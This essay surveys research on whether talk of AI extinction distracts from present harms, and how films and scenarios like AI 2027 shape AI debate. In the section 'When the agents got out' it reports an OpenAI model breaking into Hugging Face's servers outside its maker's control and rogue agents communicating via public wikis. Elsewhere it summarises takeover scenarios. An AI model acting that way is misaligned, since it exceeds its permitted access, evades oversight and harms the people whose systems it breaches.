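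Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, objects to the demand to stop talking about extinction. He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms follow the same principle when they treat many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one would be much worse.

Price compares the risk from AI with the risk from flying. With about 100,000 commercial flights a day and three serious accidents a year, aviation has roughly one accident for every 10 million flights, which he offers as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the species. Carlsmith's original estimate of 5% is 500,000 times higher. The comparison is loose, because airlines take their risk millions of times and humanity would face this one once. Even so, anyone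 who wants to ignore the danger has to be extremely confident that Carlsmith is wrong.

One objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that a big enough imaginary loss would then justify any precaution, however unlikely the loss. Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That answers the objection in this case, but his principle still doesn't determine how much attention is enough. Money spent on a huge risk is wasted if it doesn't reduce the risk. The principle also doesn't show that attention to extinction takes none away from present harms. Price accepts that time and money are limited, though he thinks this is a reason to work on near and distant risks together.

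### Five headlines about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives make people less concerned about the immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses in advance so that they couldn't choose them to fit the results.

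The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The fourth group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in content.

Participants then rated statements about all three kinds of outcome. Depending on the study, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how big its impact would be if it happened. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings, with p-values in brackets that allow for the number of tests:

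| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (< .01) | – | +0.25 (.01) |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 (.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 (< .01) | – | +0.12 (.22) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 (.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (.37) | +0.07 (.71) |
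| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (.051) | +0.11 (.67) |

Reading the headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The changes of 0.28 and 0.25 are 6% or 7% of the width of the scale, about the same as in other single-session experiments on stories and warnings.

Ratings of immediate harms rose in six of the seven estimates, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people. In Study 1, the rise in AI's perceived capability to cause immediate harms was clearly significant, as expected if worries reinforce each other. But that rise was smaller in Study 3 and was no longer significant after the adjustment, so the evidence for reinforcement isn't strong either.

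The exception is Study 2, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. That difference is not trivial, at nearly 5% of the scale, and its adjusted p-value of .051 is too close to .05 to justify ignoring it. A better reason for doubt is that Study 3, with 1,800 more people, found a rise of 0.11 points. Judging by its p-value, Study 3's result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, but not with a fall as large as Study 2's. The simple average of the two studies is a fall of about 0.16 points, less than 2% of the scale.

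Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and if none had been true, about three would still have passed an unadjusted test by chance. The fall in Study 2 may be one of these flukes. It may also be related to that study's British participants, since the other studies had none. The paper's title is worded more strongly than its text, in which Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction.

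Regardless of what they had read, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. But they rated the impact of the two about equally. Taken literally, this means that a catastrophe for humanity would matter about as much as bias or lost jobs. Perhaps people scored mass unemployment so high on the ten-point scale that they had no room to score a catastrophe higher, or perhaps the catastrophe seemed too unreal to judge. Price's principle depends on the difference in size between the two harms, and there is no sign in these answers that people applied the principle.

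In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" draw attention away from present ones. That is a fair reading of the experiments, which tested five headlines rather than a film or novel and measured only individuals' opinions soon after reading. Nobody seems to have tested whether watching *The Terminator* makes people care less about present harms such as fraud.

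### When people have to choose

Participants in these experiments could give both extinction and misinformation nine out of ten, but a political campaigner has to choose what to put on a leaflet. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* describes an October 2025 test of 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each of the 1,063 American participants saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

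Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. According to the abstract, existential risk was the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the body of the paper it ranks fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Some theme has to come last in a test like this, even if people find all the messages persuasive. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about extinction. Wording certainly mattered for mental health, where one message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality lowered the result for the whole theme.

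The researchers work for organizations that campaign or advise on policy, and they take the risk of extinction seriously. They recommend talking about jobs and children because they think this will build support for rules that reduce that risk too. So at least some people who fear a takeover want campaigners to talk more about immediate harms, which would be surprising if the distraction hypothesis were right.

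The ranking doesn't test the hypothesis, because everyone chose from the same themes. Researchers could combine the two methods by showing one group headlines about extinction first, then checking whether that group picked messages about jobs less often. But a theme that moved so few of the 1,063 Americans polled seems unlikely to take much of the public's attention. It could still distract journalists and ministers, who don't choose their subjects based on polls.

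### What newspapers and governments cover

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 English-language news articles about negative effects of AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. About half (50.6%) mentioned societal risks such as job loss and political deception, and a third (32.9%) mentioned legal risks and threats to people's rights. Only 7.2% mentioned existential risks, compared with roughly 13% each for privacy and discrimination and 1.9% for environmental damage.

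Existential risks appeared somewhat more often in right-leaning outlets (9.1% of articles) than in left-leaning ones (6.8%). *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) also describes right-leaning American outlets as dwelling on AI's potential to cause mass harm or extinction. But Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, found that three leading American newspapers emphasize everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures.

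The percentages from the 27 countries are approximate because a language model sorted the articles with only moderate accuracy, though the researchers kept only the six categories in which it missed least. Paywalls and dead links also blocked access to roughly three quarters of the articles they wanted. Even so, the figures suggest that the press is not obsessed with doom.

A fall in the share of AI coverage about present harms doesn't show that talk of doom has drawn attention away from them. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 articles about AI in one month, 30 of them on discrimination. A famous scientist then warns of extinction, and the next month the newspaper runs 200 articles about AI, 40 of them on discrimination. The share has fallen from 30% to 20%, but readers have ten more articles about discrimination. To measure distraction, researchers would need to estimate how many articles about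 discrimination the newspaper would have run without the warning. No published study appears to have done this.

AI coverage may also displace coverage of unrelated subjects. Simon (2026), in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, searched more than 1,600 English-language news outlets and found that AI stayed at around 10% of coverage from January 2025 to June 2026, while climate change received very little. He counted all news about AI, so stories about extinction may make up little of that share.

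For governments, the best count comes from Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*. They analyzed 684 American federal documents about AI, both proposed and enacted, from January 2020 to January 2026. The last column of the table shows how many of the documents that mention a risk also set out detailed measures against it:

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Share of mentions with detailed measures |
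|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 22% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 26% |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 160 | 23% | 39% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 33% |
| Discrimination | 87 | 13% | 43% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 26% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5% | 19% |

The takeover scenario is mainly in the row about AI pursuing its own goals, though some of the documents on dangerous capabilities may concern it too. Privacy, fraud and discrimination all get more mentions. Jobs, the theme that Americans found most compelling in the message test, get about as few as runaway AI, so it is hard to blame runaway AI for crowding them out. (A language model did the sorting here as well, and the count leaves out general laws, including those against discrimination, that also apply to AI.)

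State laws point the same way. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the AI laws that states had passed by September 2024 mostly dealt with matters such as privacy, deepfakes and discrimination. That month Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk from the largest models, and Swoboda and colleagues note that he signed several on deepfakes and fake content. (California did pass a narrower law on catastrophic risk a year later.)

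The critics' strongest example is the British government's November 2023 summit, which concentrated on existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues think this focus was reasonable for an international meeting, just as climate summits concentrate on global warming rather than habitat loss. They also point out that Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement.

None of these counts can show what governments would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction; they might have passed more laws on discrimination. After Hoes and Gilardi's paper came out, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton and a prominent critic of AI hype, wrote that he had been wrong to support the distraction argument, and that campaigners on the two kinds of risk had often benefited from each other's policy work. His change of mind carries some weight, but it is still one person's reading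 of events.

### Money and careers

Concern about existential risk has attracted money. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute alone received more than $600 million to work on the problem. Organizations that study immediate harms receive far less. In August 2023, for example, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years.

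This contrast doesn't show that one group took money from the other. The people who fund work on extinction might otherwise have given to malaria research or kept the money. The League's grant also came a few months after warnings about extinction peaked, yet it was much larger than the $570,000 over five years that Ford gave it in 2021. Swoboda and colleagues likewise cite continued funding for AI ethics organizations as evidence against distraction. A few grants can rule out a collapse in funding but not a slower loss, especially as foundations often take months to decide.

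No study seems to have tracked donors' choices over time or examined where researchers on existential risk would otherwise have worked. Some might have studied bias, gone to AI companies, or stayed in physics. A cheap first step would be to survey young researchers about the jobs they turned down.

### When the agents got out

Both sides of this debate have usually treated existential risk as speculative and immediate harm as documented. The July 2026 break-in to Hugging Face's servers doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it did immediate harm but was carried out by an OpenAI model acting outside the company's control. By September, Willison was writing about OpenAI's "rogue agents" communicating through public wikis.

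The research company Engagious was testing messages about AI risk at the time, with groups of conservative and liberal men and women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each point. The July script supported its warnings of catastrophe by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, the company replaced the three executives with the story of the Hugging Face break-in.

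Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. They no longer dismissed future dangers as fearmongering. They also began to mention films, including *2001* and *The Terminator*, though the script may have prompted this, since it now included an acknowledgement that the danger sounded like Hollywood.

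Engagious gives no sample size, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the break-in story may not explain all of the improvement. The company was also looking for a message in favor of safety rules. Its most useful finding for this debate is that participants in July supported six specific policies, including a requirement to report incidents and an emergency off switch, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. The script that worked best in August began with jobs, privacy and harm to children, then used the break-in to connect these to the larger dangers.

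The break-in makes part of the takeover scenario less speculative, but it didn't show that a model could hold on to power while people tried to stop it, which the later steps of Carlsmith's argument require. Hanna and Bender wrote in Scientific American of "the fantasy of all-powerful machines possibly going rogue". The break-in showed that a model can go rogue, but that model was far from all-powerful.

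Incidents like the break-in will make distraction harder to measure. In Hung and colleagues' scheme, a law passed in response to it could be classed as addressing AI pursuing its own goals, cyberattacks or security weaknesses. A researcher who chose the first category would find more attention to doom than one who chose the last. In 2024, Hoes and Gilardi found that people's answers about existential and immediate risks formed two separate clusters, but nobody appears to have checked whether they still do. If the clusters have merged, researchers may need to test whether runaway agents now draw attention away from less dramatic harms, such as software that underpays workers or biased systems that reject tenants.

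## How catastrophe stories are used in public argument about AI

People in the Engagious dial tests mentioned *2001* and *The Terminator* once the danger of AI seemed real to them. Critics of AI doom cite the same films to argue that the danger isn't real. Interviews, text analysis and a few well-documented cases show both uses, but they don't show which one persuades more people.

### A picture that everyone recognizes

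New things are easier to explain by comparing them with something the listener already knows. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023, and many of the interviewees struggled to describe their work to outsiders. Deepak, a data scientist, lets his family think he does something like software engineering, because many of his uncles work in software. A campaigner who mentions Skynet is doing much the same thing, using an inaccurate but familiar comparison to avoid a longer explanation.

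Anthis and colleagues also used a computer to sort the words in millions of news articles and tweets about AI into topics. One Twitter topic was science fiction films, and the five terms closest to its center included "robocop" and "terminator". The five closest to the center of the existential risk topic were "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out", none of which refers to a film. People on Twitter therefore discussed both killer robots in films and human extinction, but five terms per topic are too few to tell how often they discussed the two together.

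The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the risk of an AI takeover, but Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures program, complains in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that in the early days "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it". A metal skeleton with red eyes suggests that dangerous AI is malicious and has a robot body, two of the misconceptions that the institute tries to correct. Javorsky is speaking from memory and didn't count the articles, which might have attracted fewer readers with a less dramatic picture, such as a photograph of a data center. The pictures may also have done less harm than the institute feared, since menacing film images made no difference to opinions of AI in an experiment by Bingaman, Brewer and Paintsil.

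The institute has responded by sponsoring other stories. In its Worldbuilding Competition, teams imagine futures with friendly AI. It also runs a contest with Hollywood, Health & Society and other organizations for television scripts about fair uses of AI. The first winning script is about a murder in a town where AI serves all the residents equally.

### "Science fiction" as a dismissal

*Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) reports interviews with 25 scholars, held in the summer of 2020, in fields ranging from computing to literature. The interviewers asked which stories about AI were most common and which were missing. The scholars mentioned *The Terminator* most often, followed by *2001*. Almost all thought superintelligence belonged in fiction. One scientist called human-level AI "more of a question for science fiction" than a realistic prospect.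 Another was annoyed by talk of both lost jobs and human extinction because, in their view, no AI system could do anything like what most humans can do.

The scientist's description of AI was reasonable in 2020, but it is badly out of date now. This is easy to miss because the label "science fiction" sounds like a judgment about what is possible, when the scientist was describing what machines could do that summer.

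The paper's abstract states that the dominant stories "distract and mislead" the public. The interviews can't establish this, because Chubb and colleagues studied what experts believe about the stories, as they acknowledge, and did not ask the public anything. (The first half of the claim is a version of the distraction hypothesis, for which Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence.)

The scholars were more convincing about what the stories leave out. One pointed out that AI does a lot of useful work in factories, farms and postal sorting, where storytellers and the public spend little time. Another proposed testing stories about AI by replacing "AI" with "software" and seeing whether they still make sense. *2001* does rather well on this test. A third described HAL's behavior as a specification error, because the system put the mission above the lives of the crew.

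Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, uses the dismissal more aggressively in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, observe that the manifesto associates people who worry about technology with Frankenstein and the Terminator, and often dismisses them as "Luddites" or "communists". They compare it with two other texts to see how a picture of AI's future leads to a view of how to govern it:

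| Text | Picture of the future | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Superintelligent AI wipes out humanity | Countries halt or strictly limit development together |
| *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* | Technology brings growth and abundance | Governments stay out of the way |
| The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute | Technology serves marginalized communities | Communities can refuse harmful systems |

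Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that such pictures narrow the options governments consider. They examine one text from each camp, which is enough to show that each picture comes with a matching policy, but not that any government adopted a policy because of a picture. People's policy preferences could also shape which picture they favor. An investor who already dislikes regulation has a good reason to prefer a story in which regulators are the villains.

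### What the two sides disagree about

If people who fear AI had simply mistaken films for reality, they should disagree with everyone else about what AI can do today. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of disagreements about AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, on which many scientists and technology executives have discussed AI. They used language models to extract each guest's arguments, split them into premises and compare optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones. They found 7,526 pairs of arguments about existential risk with conflicting conclusions.

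The table compares the content of those arguments with the two sides' root disagreements, which are the ones that don't depend on any others.

| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

About two thirds of the root disagreements are about causes and forecasts, and the rest are about definitions. For example, Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. But LeCun expects progress to be gradual enough for people to develop countermeasures, while Yampolskiy thinks there would be no second chance after a failure.

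Koçak and colleagues write that opposing sides "rarely" divide over current facts, which is a bit overstated, since facts account for nearly a fifth of the roots of disagreement. Guests on one podcast may also argue differently from the public. Still, these experts don't seem to be confusing fiction with fact. They disagree mostly about how one event would lead to another in a future that nobody can observe. Films are full of such sequences, and one could plausibly stand in for missing evidence.

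### When a fear comes from a film

It is doubtful that films are why people fear AI, and this weakens the common argument that the fear is unfounded because films are made up. Liang and Lee found only a very weak link between watching science fiction and fearing AI, and few participants in the killer-robots experiment mentioned science fiction when they explained their fears.

Even if every fear of AI came from a film, it wouldn't follow that those fears are unfounded. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for the mistake of judging a belief by its origin instead of by the reasons for and against it. *WarGames* prompted Ronald Reagan to ask about computer break-ins, but the answer depended on how secure the computers were.

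The origin of a belief still affects how much weight it deserves. Someone whose only reason to expect an AI takeover is *The Terminator* has no good reason to expect one, although it could still happen. Similarly, if a campaigner cites a poll showing widespread fear as evidence that AI is dangerous, that evidence is weaker if the respondents all got the fear from the same film, because their answers are not independent.

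Dismissing worry about AI because it came from films would also discredit optimism that came from films. A person may trust AI because they grew up with Commander Data and R2-D2, but this doesn't show that AI is dangerous. Carlsmith's case for taking the risk seriously has six premises, none of which relies on a film. A critic who wants to reject it has to say which premise is less likely than Carlsmith estimates, and knowing where the worry came from doesn't help with that.

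### Fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is extremely worried about AI and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, also warns against drawing conclusions about the real world from fiction. He first used the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" for this in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) complains that when he tries to introduce the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time the first response is about *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

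Authors choose events that make a good story. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asks when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, without warning and with nothing to replace it. He thinks this may be much more probable than heroes fighting off an army of robots, but it "wouldn't be much fun to watch".

Authors also can't write "I don't know". Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which the hero boards an alien spacecraft, carrying a weapon that has a 30% chance of being a titanium sword, 20% a crowbar and 45% a black disc from Stonehenge. Forecasts need probabilities like these, which would ruin a story.

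His third complaint is that a film determines which possibility people discuss. He measures evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds of a claim. A future as specific as the one in *The Matrix*, with people kept in capsules, might begin as one possibility among 2<sup>100</sup>. After 98 bits, its odds would still be only one to four, but a handful more would make it almost certain. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to make that future worth considering. Someone who starts by asking whether AI will put people in capsules has skipped the search for that evidence, even if they answer no.

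Yudkowsky thinks viewers treat the plots of the films like historical cases, as if they had happened on some other planet. He doesn't think viewers believe the films, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on the date of Skynet's attack. Treating the plots this way is the availability heuristic again, and it fits the Budapest students who found robot wars easy to imagine but didn't expect them. Yudkowsky caught himself doing it too when someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain implants. He protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realized that he was arguing about a fictional character's medical history as if it were real.

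The warning applies equally to comforting stories. Someone who expects humans to beat the machines because they do in the *Terminator* films is relying on fictional evidence, and so is someone who thinks Asimov's Three Laws would keep robots safe. Bostrom's point even suggests that films make disasters look too survivable, since their plots usually need survivors.

The same point applies to Yudkowsky's own imagery. He contrasts the robot armies of *The Matrix* with a superintelligence "snapping nanotechnological fingers", which is also a vivid picture of something nobody has seen. He has arguments for it, but the case for believing it has to rest on those arguments rather than on the image.

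### More detail, less probability

An event with several parts can't be more probable than any one of them. Tomorrow is less likely to be both rainy and windy than to be rainy. People who judge the combination to be more likely commit the conjunction fallacy. In an experiment that Yudkowsky describes in *Burdensome Details* (2007), 68% of participants thought President Reagan was more likely to both support unwed mothers and cut support to local governments than to support unwed mothers. The second detail made the prediction sound more like Reagan.

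Participants may have taken the shorter statement to mean that Reagan would support unwed mothers without making the cuts. But Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* reports that the effect also appears when separate groups each judge only one of the statements. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates.

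The forecasters' mistake is partly understandable, because the mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of a cause that the first group hadn't considered. A detailed story can be useful in the same way, but it can't be more likely than the outcome it leads to, since that outcome could come about in other ways.

If a scenario makes 20 claims, and each has a 90% chance of being right provided that the earlier ones are, the whole scenario has about a 12% chance of being entirely right. Yet a reader may well find the scenario more convincing with each added claim.

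People can also overcorrect. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 2% chance. Trump won it. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought, and people tend not to raise his chances for the fifth and sixth enough. A list of stages can also leave out other routes to the same result.

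Carlsmith's estimate of AI risk also multiplies a series of probabilities, so small errors in them can produce a large error in the total. A reader who thinks each of his first five probabilities is ten percentage points too low should raise the total from 5% to about 12%, and one who thinks each is ten points too high should lower it to just under 2%.

### *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story

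*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a forecast in the form of a story. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain as it uses AI to speed up its own research while a Chinese competitor tries to catch up. The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, the company keeps going and AI wipes out humanity, while in the "slowdown" ending, people pause in time to keep control.

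Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and his co-authors chose this form mainly because most claims about the future of AI are too vague to check. Dates and figures let readers find out later who was right. They also say that writing out the full scenario made them notice questions they would otherwise have missed. In *forecasts vs. fiction*, an interview with Jasmine Sun, Kokotajlo gives an example from the war games the team played while writing. Someone suggested using advanced AI to build reliable lie detectors, so that countries could verify treaties by questioning each other's leaders every day. But the player acting as president also used the detectors to test officials' loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup.

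A third reason is that people read stories. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging, and the website credits him with "the fun parts".

Some critics have called *AI 2027* "just sci-fi". Like the argument from origins, this objection to the text's form fails because it doesn't address the evidence. *AI 2027* draws on trends in computing power and algorithms, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. A critic has to show that this material is poor or doesn't support the story. According to Sun, the LessWrong user titotal tried to do this by pointing out errors in the model behind the forecast.

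Kokotajlo accepts that the conjunction rule applies: "The probability of literally this scenario happening is extremely small." But he expects real events to broadly resemble the story. If there were 30 incompatible stories of AI takeover, each with a 1% chance, the chance of a takeover would be 30% even though each story was very unlikely. The low probability of *AI 2027* as written is therefore a reason not to plan for OpenBrain in particular, but it is no reason to be less concerned about a takeover.

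The date in the title has probably caused more confusion, and many people will remember only the title. The website calls the scenario a "best guess", but in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander describes it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning he thought there was about an 80% chance that events would go more slowly. Kokotajlo's own median had moved to 2028 before publication, and the team kept 2027 partly because it "would be annoying to change". In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been the single most likely year, with medians somewhat later. Both can be true, because the most likely single year can come before the year by which the event is 50% likely to have happened.

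In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, admits that a story can't easily include a sentence such as "with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI". It also warns that people, including the writers, judge events to be more likely once they have imagined them in detail. The group still recommends writing scenarios to test policies. When it drafted one in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, it realized that neither country could verify the other's compliance, so it added an earlier program to develop verification technology.

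The same essay comes close to using fictional evidence. To show the limits of laws that make AI companies liable for damage, it asks readers to imagine that events are unfolding as in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain doesn't know whether it can trust its best system and its competitor is two months behind. Liability doesn't solve the problem in that situation. But this weakens the case for liability only to the extent that the situation is likely, and the story isn't evidence that it is. The essay concedes that readers may find the scenario implausible, and welcomes argument about which futures are more likely.

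More scenarios would help, since a reader who has read ten is less likely to mistake one for a prophecy. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) points out that Shell and the UN's climate panel have long combined narratives with quantitative models. Kokotajlo's team held a contest for alternatives to *AI 2027*, but it drew only about 15 entries, most of which he considered very poor.

Sun also asked Kokotajlo whether stories like his could be self-fulfilling, because AI models learn from text and might pick up the idea of a takeover from *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo compared such a model to a moon rocket with raccoons in its machinery. He said someone should take the raccoons out, but nobody should get on that rocket. If a few stories in the training data can make a system seize power, its makers understand it too poorly to build it safely. This is a good answer to people who would blame the storytellers,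 though it concedes that the stories might do some harm.

### *The AI Doc*

The documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026), by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, has Roher as its protagonist. He is about to become a father and wants to know what kind of world his child will live in. The team spoke to about 140 experts in advance, and Roher interviewed more than 40 of them, according to *"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer* (Silverstein, 2026), an article for the Sundance festival, where the film premiered in January. His interviewees include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg declined. Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo also appear, as does Emily Bender, who considers an AI takeover a fantasy.

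*The AI Doc* covers extinction alongside deepfake abuse, suicides linked to ChatGPT and the environmental cost of data centers. The synopsis on The Numbers describes it as "a stark wake-up call" about both the dangers and the promise of AI. Roher told the festival audience that it was really a film about his family.

Critics mostly liked *The AI Doc*, and Rotten Tomatoes counted 89% of 53 reviews as positive, but they disagreed about whether the film should have reached a conclusion. RogerEbert.com's *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review* praised it for trying to start a conversation instead. Ty Burr gave it two and a half stars out of four and wrote that it "doesn't go nearly far enough", and FilmSpeak's review also found it too shallow. Chuck Bowen thought it failed to make a case for trusting the people building AI.

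In a review for Big Picture Big Sound, Shave expected the film to feel like "a gripping panic attack" to people who follow AI casually and to offer little to those who already know the debate. Newcomers to the subject were also the most affected in the Harvard audience. On Rotten Tomatoes, one viewer liked how real the film was and is worried about the future, while another found it boring and is "pretty sure there is nothing to fear about AI".

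Flickering Myth's reviewer thought the box office for *The AI Doc* was worth watching, because a large enough audience might demand safeguards. The audience in theaters was small. The film made $646,020 from 786 theaters in its opening weekend, or about $820 per theater, and roughly $1.27 million in total, according to The Numbers. At $12 a ticket, that total is a little over 100,000 people. Two months earlier, *Melania*, a documentary about the First Lady, had opened to about $7 million, which Fortune (2026) called the best start for a documentary in 14 years, excluding concert films. Many more people may have seen *The AI Doc* at home, since it has been available to stream since 14 April, but no viewing figures seem to be public.
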